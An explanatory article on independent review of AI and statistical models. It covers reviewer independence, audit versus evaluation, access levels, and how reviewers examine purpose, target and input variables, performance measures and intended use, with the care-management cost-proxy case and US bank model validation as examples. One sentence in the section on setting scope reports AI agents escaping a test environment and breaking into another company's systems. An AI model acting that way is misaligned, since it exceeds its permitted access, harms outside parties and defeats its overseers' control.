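# Independent review of AI models: how outsiders examine purpose, variables, methods and intended use

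## What an independent review of an AI model is

An independent review of an AI model is an examination by people who did not build the model and do not answer to those who did. Outsiders now review models that help banks lend, hospitals detect illness, welfare agencies choose cases and employers hire, as well as the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The law requires some of these reviews, companies request others, and outsiders conduct some without anyone's permission.

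An independent review of an AI model mainly examines its purpose, variables, methods and intended use. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reviewed a tool that a large public agency was testing to help it allocate housing assistance. Before the tool went into use, they interviewed seven people: three who had designed and built it, one leader, and three staff members who would work with its output. An outsider reviewing such a tool would start by asking what it is for and whether it would do better than the way staff allocate housing now. The reviewer would also ask what it predicts about a family and from which facts, whether anyone tested it on applicants whose records were not used to build it, and whether caseworkers will use its output as the designers intended.

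The developer (the organisation that builds a model) and the deployer (the one that uses it to make or support decisions) could review the model themselves, and they know more about it than any outside reviewer. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), grants that self-assessment is often the place to start and that internal methods are more mature than external ones. But people who assess their own system may be too lenient, and firms often don't share the results.

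### Who counts as independent

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for checking things against requirements, defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. So a consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, just as an employee would be. Under the standard, a third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Regulators count as second parties because they represent users. Writers on AI tend to use "third-party review" more loosely, generally to mean a review by any body outside both the developer and the deployer.

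*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires independent evaluators to be free to choose methods, interpret results and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Someone who writes test questions for another institute to run takes part in the evaluation but does not control it.

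Independence also comes in degrees. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) rank reviewers from least to most independent: people reviewing their own work, another team under the same managers, an outside firm paid by the reviewed party, and a reviewer who is appointed and paid by someone other than the reviewed party and can enforce a right of access.

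Internal auditors work for the organisation but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. According to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, listed companies, financial firms and public bodies routinely have an internal audit unit. Its staff are supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information, and a company may outsource some or all of the work. Opinions differ on whether this is independent enough. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, class internal audit as self-assessment, and Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that outsiders rarely hear the results. The auditors' independence depends largely on who built the model. A hospital's auditors share a boss with the builders if the hospital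 built the model itself, but not if it bought the model from a vendor.

In most third-party audits of algorithms, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the developer or deployer hires the outside reviewer as a client. Lam and colleagues accept this arrangement as independent if the payment is subject to rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as it is supposed to be in financial auditing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, lists three reasons for developers to want such a reviewer: building confidence in safety claims, adding independence of method and filling gaps in expertise.

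A regulator's authority to examine an AI model comes from law rather than a contract. Lam and colleagues compare this kind of examination to the US Food and Drug Administration's inspections of food and drugs. Regulators can also return, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) describes regulatory inspection as a way to monitor an AI system's behaviour over time.

Journalists, academics and campaigners also review models uninvited. In a well-known example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that the US justice system used to predict reoffending, and exposed bias against defendants of colour, as Verma and colleagues recount. These researchers have no obligations to the developer, and they often work only with what is publicly available. Lam and colleagues would not call the result an audit, because the researchers lack access.

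### What the reviewer compares with what

People use "evaluation", "validation", "audit", "impact assessment" and "certification" almost interchangeably. It helps to ask what the reviewer sets beside what.

Evaluation is the broadest term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that operates it. Someone evaluating the housing tool might compare its predictions with what later happened to the applicants and report a figure. The evaluator doesn't need a pass mark but does need to know what the figure measures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises outside evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before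 they run anything.

In validation, the reviewer assesses whether the model is suitable for a particular use. The ISO/IEC vocabulary contrasts this with verification, which means confirming that a statement is true. Suppose the housing tool's developer reports that it was right in 80% of last year's cases. A reviewer can verify that figure from the records, but the figure alone does not show whether the tool is good enough to rank next winter's applicants, which is a question for validation.

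In an audit, the reviewer checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The criteria may be the developer's own claims or may come from an outside source, such as a law or a standard. According to NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), the advantage of checking claims is that the answer is more likely to be a clear yes or no. Outside criteria can be narrow, such as whether the tool is accurate or discriminates unlawfully, or can extend to areas such as governance, privacy and security.

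Many published "audits" do not meet this definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a survey of audits of AI components working together in larger systems, requires an audit to have an independent auditor, follow a standard systematically, and evaluate the whole system. Most of the audits it covers look more like evaluations. More than 66% are concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents do not specify an auditor role.

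An impact assessment compares the world with the model to the world without it, often before launch and usually from inside the organisation. Lam and colleagues distinguish it from an audit because its output is open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit should end in a determination such as pass or fail. A pass may lead to certification. *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum (IAF), repeats the ISO/IEC definition, "third-party attestation", meaning that an outside body has compared the evidence with a standard and vouches for the result.

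What should the criteria of an audit cover? NTIA drew up a list after a public consultation, and calls it far from exhaustive:

- Is the system fit for purpose in the setting where people intend to use it, are likely to use it or already do? Are its processes, controls and performance as claimed?
- Has the system's risk come down far enough, in the view of independent evaluators or by suitable benchmarks?
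- Do the data behind its design, training, testing and operation have a sound origin and adequate quality, relevance and breadth, under proper governance?
- Does the organisation consult workers, consumers and communities, monitor the system periodically and fix new risks? Does someone with enough power, and no direct part in building or running the system, review it internally?
- Is there enough documentation for an evaluator to answer the questions above?
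- Has the developer or deployer told people in plain language about the use of AI, the training data and the system's limits?
- Can people interpret the system well enough to question its outputs?
- Does the organisation contribute adequately to a database of harmful incidents?

An audit that only checks claims needs just the first item on the list. About half of the items concern the organisation rather than the model, so a reviewer with access only to the model cannot complete the list.

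### Before use, and again later

A pre-deployment review takes place before anyone relies on the model, so the reviewer has to test it under conditions that resemble the expected use. Once the model is in use, the reviewer can examine real decisions. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that outsiders can join a pre-deployment review only if the developer invites them or a law requires it. This helps explain why, as the Ada Lovelace Institute observes, audits usually take place after a system is in use. Verma and colleagues warn that if a review waits until then, harm can spread before anyone corrects it.

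Passing a review once doesn't guarantee that a model will remain suitable. Suppose the housing tool passes in January. In March a factory closes, and families apply who are very different from those in the old records. In May the agency redesigns its form, and a blank that used to mean "no income" now means "did not answer". In July another department starts using the scores to decide whom to investigate for fraud, a use nobody tested. In September the vendor installs an updated model. The January report may still describe the original tool accurately, but the tool, the applicants and the way the scores are used have since changed.

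Periodic review means repeating the examination at intervals while the model is in use, because findings can go out of date. The interval should depend on what changes. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, Brundage and colleagues think a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that reviewers state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when an assumption fails. Reviewers would examine slow-moving matters such as governance in depth at intervals, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the rest. Gomez and colleagues likewise expect tests of a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest and reviews of governance slowest.

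### What the reviewer gets to see

With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs to a model and see the outputs. The reviewer can, for example, submit pairs of invented housing applications that differ only in postcode and compare the results, but cannot see how the model arrived at them. With white-box access, the reviewer can also inspect the model's internals, including its parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat the two as ends of a scale. In their experiments, a reviewer first sees only the model's answer, then the raw score behind it, then the model's inner layers one after another. The middle of the scale is called grey-box access.

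Even deep access to a model doesn't include context such as the training data, for which Diakopoulos uses the term "outside-the-box" access. Gomez and colleagues sort what an auditor might need into structural information (policies, organisation charts), procedural information (internal reports, system documentation), operational information (staff interviews, incident records) and technical information (code, logs, test results). Which of these matters depends on the question. Inspecting the housing tool's parameters won't show whether caseworkers ignore its advice on busy days, but interviewing staff might. Reviewers also need enough queries and computing power, which Goyal and colleagues find can sometimes make up for limited access to the model.

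### From scope to report

An invited review starts by setting its scope, which is the systems, questions, data and dates it will cover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a written agreement on access rights, the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the reviewer, and warns that every form of access a reviewer will need is hard to foresee. The scope can be very small. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days on seven questions agreed in advance. Uninvited researchers choose their own questions without negotiating a scope.

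To gather evidence, Kim and colleagues first identify the people in each role, from leaders and developers to the staff who use the output and the communities it affects. They interview those people, then collect data, code, models and documents. The reviewer then either tests the system directly or checks the tests that the organisation has already run. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits for clients, prefer checking because it is cheaper for firms with many models and because, they argue, auditors lack critical distance from their own tests. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. Another weakness of checking is that the organisation has usually decided what to test.

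The report should then give the scope, whether the system met each criterion, the work done, the auditor's opinion and a statement on the auditor's independence. Kim and colleagues also let the reviewer conclude that access was inadequate to perform the evaluation, so the reviewer doesn't have to pass or fail a system on thin evidence. The reviewed organisation may get to correct factual errors before publication. Brundage and colleagues would let it publish a redacted version while its board reads the full report. The organisation then responds, ideally by fixing the problems the reviewer found. At the next review, someone checks whether it followed the recommendations and, if not, what prevented it.

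An independent review cannot by itself compel the organisation to act. Diakopoulos describes an audit as producing information, which regulators, courts, citizens' groups or others must then act on. Often they cannot, because most auditors, as Lam and colleagues note, publish neither their procedures nor their results, frequently under confidentiality agreements with clients. Any force a finding has comes from outside the review, such as from a law that forbids use without a pass, a buyer who refuses to sign, or a board that heeds the finding. In the United States, a finding that a company's claim about its product is false is among the easier ones to act on, because consumer protection law already provides remedies against false commercial claims, as NTIA points out.

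## What the reviewer examines: purpose, variables, methods and intended use

A model with sound methods can still fail an independent review because of its purpose, its variables or the way people use it.

Obermeyer and colleagues (*Science*, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", programmes with few places that give people with complex medical needs a higher level of care. The algorithm ranked patients by predicted cost. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* recounts, it predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally sick white patients.

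Two existing review forms illustrate what reviewers request. One is the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate. It is a set of optional questionnaires that examiners can send to an insurer. They cover how many AI systems the insurer uses and where, how it governs them, its high-risk models, and the data behind those models. Twelve states have been piloting the form since March 2026, according to the minutes of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), and version 5.0 draws on that pilot. PYMNTS, in *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, reported plans for a version 6.0 and then a version 7.0, which regulators were to consider adopting at their fall meeting.

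The other form is the Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024). The Coalition, a US association of health systems, technology companies and others, wrote version 0.3 mainly for organisations to review themselves, though outside reviewers can use it too. A "reporter" gathers the evidence, and a reviewer then marks each criterion yes, no, partial or not applicable. The Coalition intends the result to give whoever makes the go/no-go decision enough evidence, rather than to serve as a pass or a fail.

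### Purpose

A model's purpose is precise enough to test if the reviewer can think of a result that would suggest the model isn't achieving it. "Improve care for complex patients" is too vague, because almost no result would suggest that. "Each January, choose the 200 of our 10,000 patients who would gain most this year from regular calls by a nurse" is testable, because a reviewer can look up those 200 people and find out how they did.

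The reviewer asks for the business case used to approve the model, a description of how staff currently make the decision, and any targets the organisation set in advance. Interviews also help, because people may have different ideas of what the model is for. If the manager thinks the tool is meant to reduce hospital admissions, but the nurses use it to decide whose call to return first, it has two purposes and may not suit either of them.

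The Coalition's planning checklist covers purpose well. Its criteria include whether the problem is clearly defined, whether the tool would directly target that problem in its intended use, and whether it would clearly improve on existing or alternative practices. The team should also have success measures that allow a comparison with the workflow without AI. The insurance form has a single field for the purpose of each high-risk model. NAIC's sample entry for a marketing model is "Identify potential consumers interested in product". That is enough for an inventory, but an examiner could not test whether the model serves this purpose without knowing what the insurer does with the people it picks out and those it doesn't.

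An insurer also influences which of its models regulators examine closely, because it sets its own criteria for "high-risk". Regulators can check its choices against a full list of its models that describes each one's purpose and effect on consumers. NAIC did not explicitly request this list until after the pilot.

The reviewer also asks whether the job needs a model at all. A clinic may already know which patients need help but have too few nurses, in which case a ranking adds nothing. Or a simple rule, such as inviting everyone with two emergency admissions in the past year, may choose mostly the same people as the model. A model fails the review of its purpose if no decision depends on its output, or if the organisation can't say what the model is supposed to be better than.

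The care-management algorithm's purpose would probably have passed review, since the program had few places and many patients to choose from. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the case, describes the job as identifying the patients who would benefit most from additional care. These are not necessarily the sickest patients. One patient may be gravely ill and already have all the care that could help, while another with badly controlled diabetes could gain a lot from a weekly phone call. A careful reviewer would require the health system to specify which group it wanted to find before asking about data.

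### Variables

The basic document for reviewing a model's variables is the data dictionary, which lists every variable with its definition, source, units and permitted values. Without one, a reviewer can't tell whether "visits" means visits booked or visits attended.

NAIC's examiners start with a 25-row table and may also ask for a data dictionary. Each row covers a type of data, such as driving behaviour, income, education level, voice analysis, aerial imagery or social media, and the last covers anything else. The insurer explains how its model uses each type and whether the data come from inside the company or from a vendor, whom it must name. An insurer that bought its model may struggle to answer. Regulators are addressing this separately through a proposed framework for vendors of pricing and underwriting models, which is open for comment until December 30, 2026, according to NAIC's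 *Exposure Document Index*.

#### The target variable

Neither that table nor the 15 fields on each high-risk model has a place for the target variable, the quantity the developer trained the model to predict, so an insurer could fill in both without stating it exactly. The Coalition does better, with a criterion on whether the team has defined the model's outcome and documented how and when to assess it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* goes further, with a question on whether the target is an appropriate proxy for what patients need or what happens to them.

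The extra step matters because the makers of the care-management algorithm could have met the Coalition's criterion just by stating that the outcome was future health care cost. They would have had difficulty only with the further question.

A reviewer can test a target by comparing it with the model's purpose and asking who would score high on one and low on the other. If the target is cost and the purpose is to identify need, people who are ill but get little treatment would score high on need and low on cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains that health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illness, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. The lower spending reflected poorer access to care, but the algorithm treated it as a sign of better health. Researchers call this label bias, because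 the recorded outcome a model learns from is called a label.

Obermeyer and colleagues recommended a target closer to illness itself. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that switching from spending to a more direct measure of need made the selection more accurate and more equitable. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The figure comes from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues cautioned that their findings might not hold elsewhere.

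A reviewer who suspects the target can try others, and may not need much data to do so. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared three candidates: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. It used 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients, and reports that its method could identify the least biased target from a sample of that size. Even the best of the three is still a proxy. People who never see a doctor have no diagnoses on file, so a count of chronic conditions can miss some of the same people that cost missed.

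#### The input variables

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* points out that the developers of the care-management algorithm left race out of its inputs to avoid bias. This didn't help, because the bias came in through the target.

Inputs can cause the same kind of problem. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes another algorithm, which predicted how long patients would stay in hospital so that case managers could focus on those likely to leave soon. It learned that patients from poorer ZIP codes tend to stay longer. Had it been used, it would have directed help with discharge away from them. Deleting the ZIP code might not have solved the problem, since other inputs, such as the type of insurance, can carry much of the same information. Reviewers therefore test for proxies by trying to predict race or income from the model's inputs, and by removing a suspect input to see whose scores change.

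Some proxies have no obvious link to race or income. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of these is relevant to stroke itself, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work differently for people who use little.

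Developers usually justify an input by showing that it makes predictions more accurate. This argument fails if the target is a poor proxy. Suppose a model predicts health costs as a proxy for need, and someone adds a variable for how far each person lives from the nearest clinic. The predictions improve because people who live far away go less often. But for the same reason, sick people in remote places now get lower scores, so the model is worse at identifying need.

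The reviewer is similarly suspicious of missing data. A missing blood test result can mean that the doctor saw no reason to order the test, or that the patient couldn't get to the laboratory. The reviewer asks how often each variable is missing, for which groups, and what the developer put in the gaps. Filling them with the average makes the people with the most missing data look average. A useful test is to blank out some known values and see how far the scores shift.

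#### Inputs from the future

A model may also rely on information that nobody will have when it makes a real prediction, a fault known as leakage. Suppose a care-management model learns from old records that include the name of each patient's care manager. Staff fill in that field only after a patient joins the programme, so in the old records a name there is an excellent sign of serious illness. The model does very well in the developer's tests but fails when it has to choose new patients, because the field is empty for all of them.

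To find leakage, the reviewer needs to know when each value entered the database, which is often later than the event it describes. An insurance claim for a visit on March 3 may arrive in April. The reviewer then rebuilds the records as they stood at the moment of prediction and runs the model again. If performance drops sharply, the developer's original figures are unreliable. Neither review form has a field for when each input becomes available, although the Coalition asks for maps of how data move through the system.

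### Methods

The reviewer asks for the test report, the code, a description of the data used at each stage, and a record of the versions the developer tried and dropped. The NAIC's form has fields for how the insurer validated a model before using it, how it monitors the model now, and when it last ran tests. Examiners also ask whether the people who validate an in-house model are independent of those who developed it. Bank regulators divide similar validation work into three parts.

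A model nearly always does well on the cases it learned from, so developers should hold some data back for testing. They usually split the data into a training set, a second set for choosing between versions, and a test set to use once at the end. The reviewer looks for ways the sets could have mixed. If one patient's January visit is in the training set and the February visit is in the test set, the model may do well on the second visit by matching it to the first. If the developer checked 40 versions against the test set and reported the best, part of that result is luck. A stricter test uses data from a later year than the training data, or from a hospital that supplied no training data, which is closer to the conditions in which the model will be used.

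#### Four measures of performance

Suppose a model estimates the risk that each of ten patients will become seriously ill within a year, and the clinic then waits a year to see who does.

| Predicted risk | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 30% | 28% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became ill? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

The clinic offers help to everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more, which is the first five patients.

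**Sensitivity** is the share of people who became ill whom the model flagged. The model flagged three of the four people who became ill, so its sensitivity is 75%.

**Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who became ill. That is three out of five, or 60%.

**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks people across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who became ill had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one person who became ill and one who didn't. The person who became ill has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

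**Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match the observed rates. The first five patients have an average predicted risk of 60%, and three of the five became ill. The other five average 20%, and one became ill. On this small sample the model is well calibrated.

Developers often report only AUC, which is not enough. If the model had halved every risk in the table, the order of the patients would be the same and so would the AUC. But with the same 30% threshold, the clinic would flag only three people and find two of the four who became ill. The clinic also can't work out from AUC how many false alarms to expect.

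#### Comparisons, assumptions and groups

An AUC of 0.79 means little until the reviewer knows how a simpler method would have scored. That method might be a count of last year's admissions, a short formula with five inputs, or the judgement of the nurses who make the decision now. If a simple formula does nearly as well, the developer has to justify the complicated model's cost and the difficulty of explaining it. A developer who never made the comparison has left out evidence the reviewer needs.

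Developers also make many choices that could reasonably have been different, such as how many years of history to use or what counts as "seriously ill". The reviewer changes these one at a time and reruns the model. (Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to the sensitivity defined above.) If defining serious illness by two hospital admissions instead of one replaces half of the selected patients, the selection depends heavily on a decision that perhaps nobody discussed.

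Results for the whole population can hide a failure in one part of it, so the reviewer calculates the measures again for each group that matters. The Coalition wants the team to define fairness before testing. When groups differ in how often they fall ill, a model will usually perform equally well for them on some measures and unequally on others, so a team that chooses its measure after testing can pick a flattering one. New York City's hiring audits compare selection rates, using a figure called the impact ratio. The Coalition suggests comparing rates of false positives and false negatives, among other things.

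In a worked example from the Coalition for Health AI, a hospital reports that emergency admissions fell after it began using an AI tool. It also reports similar outcomes for every group except Black patients, who had more emergency admissions after discharge at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks the fairness criterion "Partial", notes the poorer outcomes and sensibly asks how the hospital chose the threshold. But "Partial" is a mild word for this finding, and someone who read only that column could easily miss the disparity.

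#### Why a test of accuracy on cost would have passed

All these measures compare a prediction with the target. If the target is wrong, they can all come out well.

In an invented example, a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition a white patient has but only $1,600 on each one a Black patient has, because Black patients find it harder to get appointments. A model predicts next year's cost perfectly, and anyone predicted to cost more than $7,000 gets a place in the programme. A white patient with four conditions will cost $8,000 and gets in, but a Black patient with four will cost $6,400 and does not. A Black patient needs five conditions, at $8,000, to get in.

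Among patients with the same score from that model, the Black patients have more illnesses. Testing the model on cost does not expose this problem. It identifies everyone who will cost more than $7,000 and nobody else, so its sensitivity and positive predictive value are both 100%, and its AUC is 1. Its forecasts match actual costs exactly within each racial group, so breaking the results down by race does not expose the problem either.

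*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have endorsed cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and cleared the model that predicted it. To see the gap between cost and illness, a reviewer has to take Black and white patients with the same score and compare them on an outcome the model wasn't predicting, such as the number of chronic conditions. This requires data on race and illness, which the developer doesn't need in order to report accuracy on cost, so a reviewer who receives only the predictions and the bills can't make the comparison.

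### Intended use

The intended use of a model covers who will use its output, whom the output is about, what action it will inform and under what conditions. The reviewer asks for the user instructions, the training material, the reasons for the threshold and, if the model is already running, a log of what people did with its output.

Two of the Coalition's planning criteria cover intended use. One is whether the team has documented the intended users and the tool's place in the course of care. The other is whether there are guidelines on when to use the output, when to consider other information and when to override it. NAIC's form has a field for limitations, including uses or data that the model's training did not cover. Another field records whether the model automates a decision, suggests one to a human, or only provides information.

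How much evidence a reviewer should demand depends on how the tool will be used. The Coalition uses a scale borrowed from medical device regulators. The same software could be in class II if its output only informs the care of a patient in critical condition, but in class IV, the highest, if it diagnoses or treats that patient.

#### Population and threshold

A model can keep the same sensitivity in a new population and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In the ten-patient example, the model caught three of the four people who became ill and wrongly flagged two of the six who didn't. Suppose a clinic applies it to 10,000 mostly healthy people, of whom 100 will become ill, and those rates stay the same. It will catch 75 of the 100 and wrongly flag 3,300 of the other 9,900. The positive predictive value falls from 60% to about 2%. So the reviewer compares the people in the test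 data with the people the deployer plans to score by age, sex and how common the outcome is. The Coalition also expects written rules on which patients to include and exclude, particularly for groups that aren't formally excluded but for whom the tool may not be valid.

The threshold often looks like a technical setting, but choosing it means deciding who gets help. Lowering it from 30% to 20% in the example would catch all four patients who became ill, but the clinic would have to help eight people instead of five. Someone has to judge whether finding the fourth patient is worth helping the extra people, and the reviewer should find out who made that judgement. In care management, the number of places often determines the threshold. The threshold then changes whenever the budget does, and test results at the old threshold no longer apply to the programme.

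#### Human override

Organisations often answer questions about risk by saying that a person makes the final decision. Edin Imsirovic, of the insurance rating agency AM Best, told the NAIC's working group in August 2026 that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about governance was that "a human is in the loop". Imsirovic had heard this mostly in conversation and had not seen much documentation.

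Imsirovic suggested that a company should be able to produce better evidence, namely a case in which a person challenged the model's result, changed it or stopped the process. The reviewer can also check whether staff have the information, time and authority to disagree. An override rate of zero over 5,000 cases probably means that nobody is checking the results, though it might mean that the model is excellent. A very high rate is also a bad sign, because staff who ignore the model are making the decision some other way, so the model's test results are no longer a good guide to what happens to patients. NAIC's examiners ask insurers whether they cut staff when they introduced a system, which is a good question to ask about any claim of human oversight.

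#### Uses ruled out

Finally, the reviewer looks for a list of prohibited uses and for safeguards against them. Scores can spread to other departments, as in the housing example. Restricting who can see the scores might prevent this, but a sentence in a manual won't. General-purpose models are harder to review in this respect because they have no single intended use.

A reviewer could reasonably have rejected the care-management algorithm for choosing patients but approved it for a hospital's finance office to forecast next year's spending. Cost would have been the right target for that forecast, and predicting it equally well for Black and white patients would have counted in the algorithm's favour.

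## Bank models in the United States: validation by people who did not build them

US bank supervisors have published guidance on validating models since at least 2000. For most of that time, the main text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On April 17, 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with a shorter and looser text, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

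By 2011 banks relied on models to approve loans, value their holdings and judge how much capital they needed, and were applying them to more complex products. The agencies saw that a bank could lose money because a model was wrong or because the bank misused a sound one, for example in a market its developers had not considered. They also wanted models checked during good times, when estimates of risk can grow too optimistic and recent data may not reflect the effects of a downturn.

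Both texts deal mostly with harm to the bank. Neither addresses whether a model treats some groups of borrowers worse than others, which is a matter for fair-lending law. A credit model can therefore pass validation without anyone comparing its effects on Black and white applicants.

### Effective challenge

Both texts rest on effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. Under the 2026 guidance, these people need the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. (The 2011 terms were competence, incentives and influence.) A bank can easily have two of these without the third. For example, a skilled statistician lacks independence if their bonus depends on the launch date, and lacks standing if the head of lending ignores their memos. In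 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested a good test of standing, which is to look for cases in which the bank changed a model because of a validation.

People who use a model also criticise it, but they are less likely to question an error that helps them. A loan officer on commission will complain sooner about a model that refuses too many applicants than about one that approves too many.

Most validators work for the bank, so their review is mostly independent of the people who built the model but not of the bank. In 2011 the agencies described model risk management as an internal process, with validators who are separate from the developers and an internal audit unit that checks whether the validators did their job. A bank may hire an outside firm, but someone at the bank has to be able to understand and evaluate the firm's results. Government examiners come from outside, but they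 mainly examine how well the bank manages its models. Builders and validators ultimately answer to the same chief executive, and neither text calls for the bank to publish the validators' findings.

### The three parts of a validation

A hypothetical bank will use a model to decide which personal loan applications to approve. The model estimates the chance that an applicant will default within two years. Its developers trained it on loans the bank made during five good years for the economy.

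#### Conceptual soundness

The validator first checks whether the model's design makes sense by reading the developers' documents and weighing the evidence for each variable and assumption. Here the training data are a concern because they cover only people to whom the bank lent, which leaves out the kind of applicant the old rules turned away, and they don't include a recession. The developers also assumed, without testing it, that each one-point rise in the ratio of debt to income adds the same amount of risk.

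The validator then changes the inputs slightly. If lowering an applicant's monthly income by $50 moves the estimated risk from 4% to 9%, the model is unstable. The validator also tests extreme values, which help show where the model stops working. For models that are hard to assess from theory, the Federal Reserve suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models.

#### Outcomes analysis

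Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the validator uses loans from a period that the developers did not use and waits until the forecast period has ended. After two years, the invented bank has results for 10,000 loans, which it sorts into four bands by predicted risk.

| Band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Observed default rate | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults |
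|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1% | 0.9% | 40 | 36 |
| B | 3,000 | 2% | 2.2% | 60 | 66 |
| C | 2,000 | 5% | 5.3% | 100 | 106 |
| D | 1,000 | 10% | 15.2% | 100 | 152 |
| All | 10,000 | 3% | 3.6% | 300 | 360 |

No forecast is exactly right, so the validator works out how much error chance alone could explain. If the true default rate in band D were 10%, the number of defaults would fall between about 81 and 119 in 19 cases out of 20. The bank had 152. The other three bands are within their ranges. (This calculation treats each default as a separate event. In a recession many borrowers default together, and the ranges should be wider.)

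The next job is to find out why. The model may lack an important variable or have the wrong form. In this case, most of the unexpected defaults came from borrowers with very heavy debts, whose risk rises faster than the developers had assumed. The developers correct the model, and the bank tests the old and new versions side by side against real outcomes. If the new version doesn't do better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one.

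#### Ongoing monitoring

Because full results take two years, the bank also tracks early warnings, such as payments missed in the first three months. As part of monitoring, it checks that the model's input data are still correct and that nobody has changed the code without approval. The bank can also compare the model with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's score, but agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right, since both could be wrong.

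Overrides are another source of evidence. Say loan officers approved 200 applicants whom the model would have refused. The model gave them an average default risk of 20%, which implies 40 defaults, but only 14 defaulted. The officers evidently used information that is missing from the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated overrides that consistently improve on a model as a sign that it needs revision.

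### Purpose and new uses

Both texts recommend starting development with a clear statement of purpose, because the purpose determines which data and tests are relevant. To choose between loan applicants, the bank mainly needs the model to rank them correctly, and the loan table shows that it does, since observed default rates rise steadily from band A to band D. But if the finance department uses the same model to decide how much money to set aside for losses, the total number of defaults matters. The model predicted 300 defaults and there were 360, so if each default costs about the same, the reserve would be a sixth too small. The table is little help in estimating how much capital the bank would need in a recession, because the bank would have to test the model on loans from a past downturn.

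Now suppose the bank wants to use the model for loans to small businesses. The owner's salary may be a poor guide to the firm's sales, and the bank has only 150 business loans, nine of which defaulted, which is too few for a proper back-test. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank should verify that the model is valid for the new use. If it lacks the data, it should tell users and senior managers and add other controls, such as a cap on loan size and an underwriter's review of every application. If validation reveals faults too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. In 2026 the agencies wrote only that sound practice "involves considering additional analysis" of the new use, along with a review of existing controls.

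A bank can also extend a model by accident, for example if it starts advertising online and attracts younger borrowers with short credit histories.

### Models bought from a vendor

Many banks buy models from vendors that keep the code, training data or method secret, but the bank still has to validate its own use of them. In 2011 the agencies told banks to require evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the model, and to expect a clear account of the model's limitations. The 2026 guidance keeps the principle and allows either internal or outside parties to do the validation.

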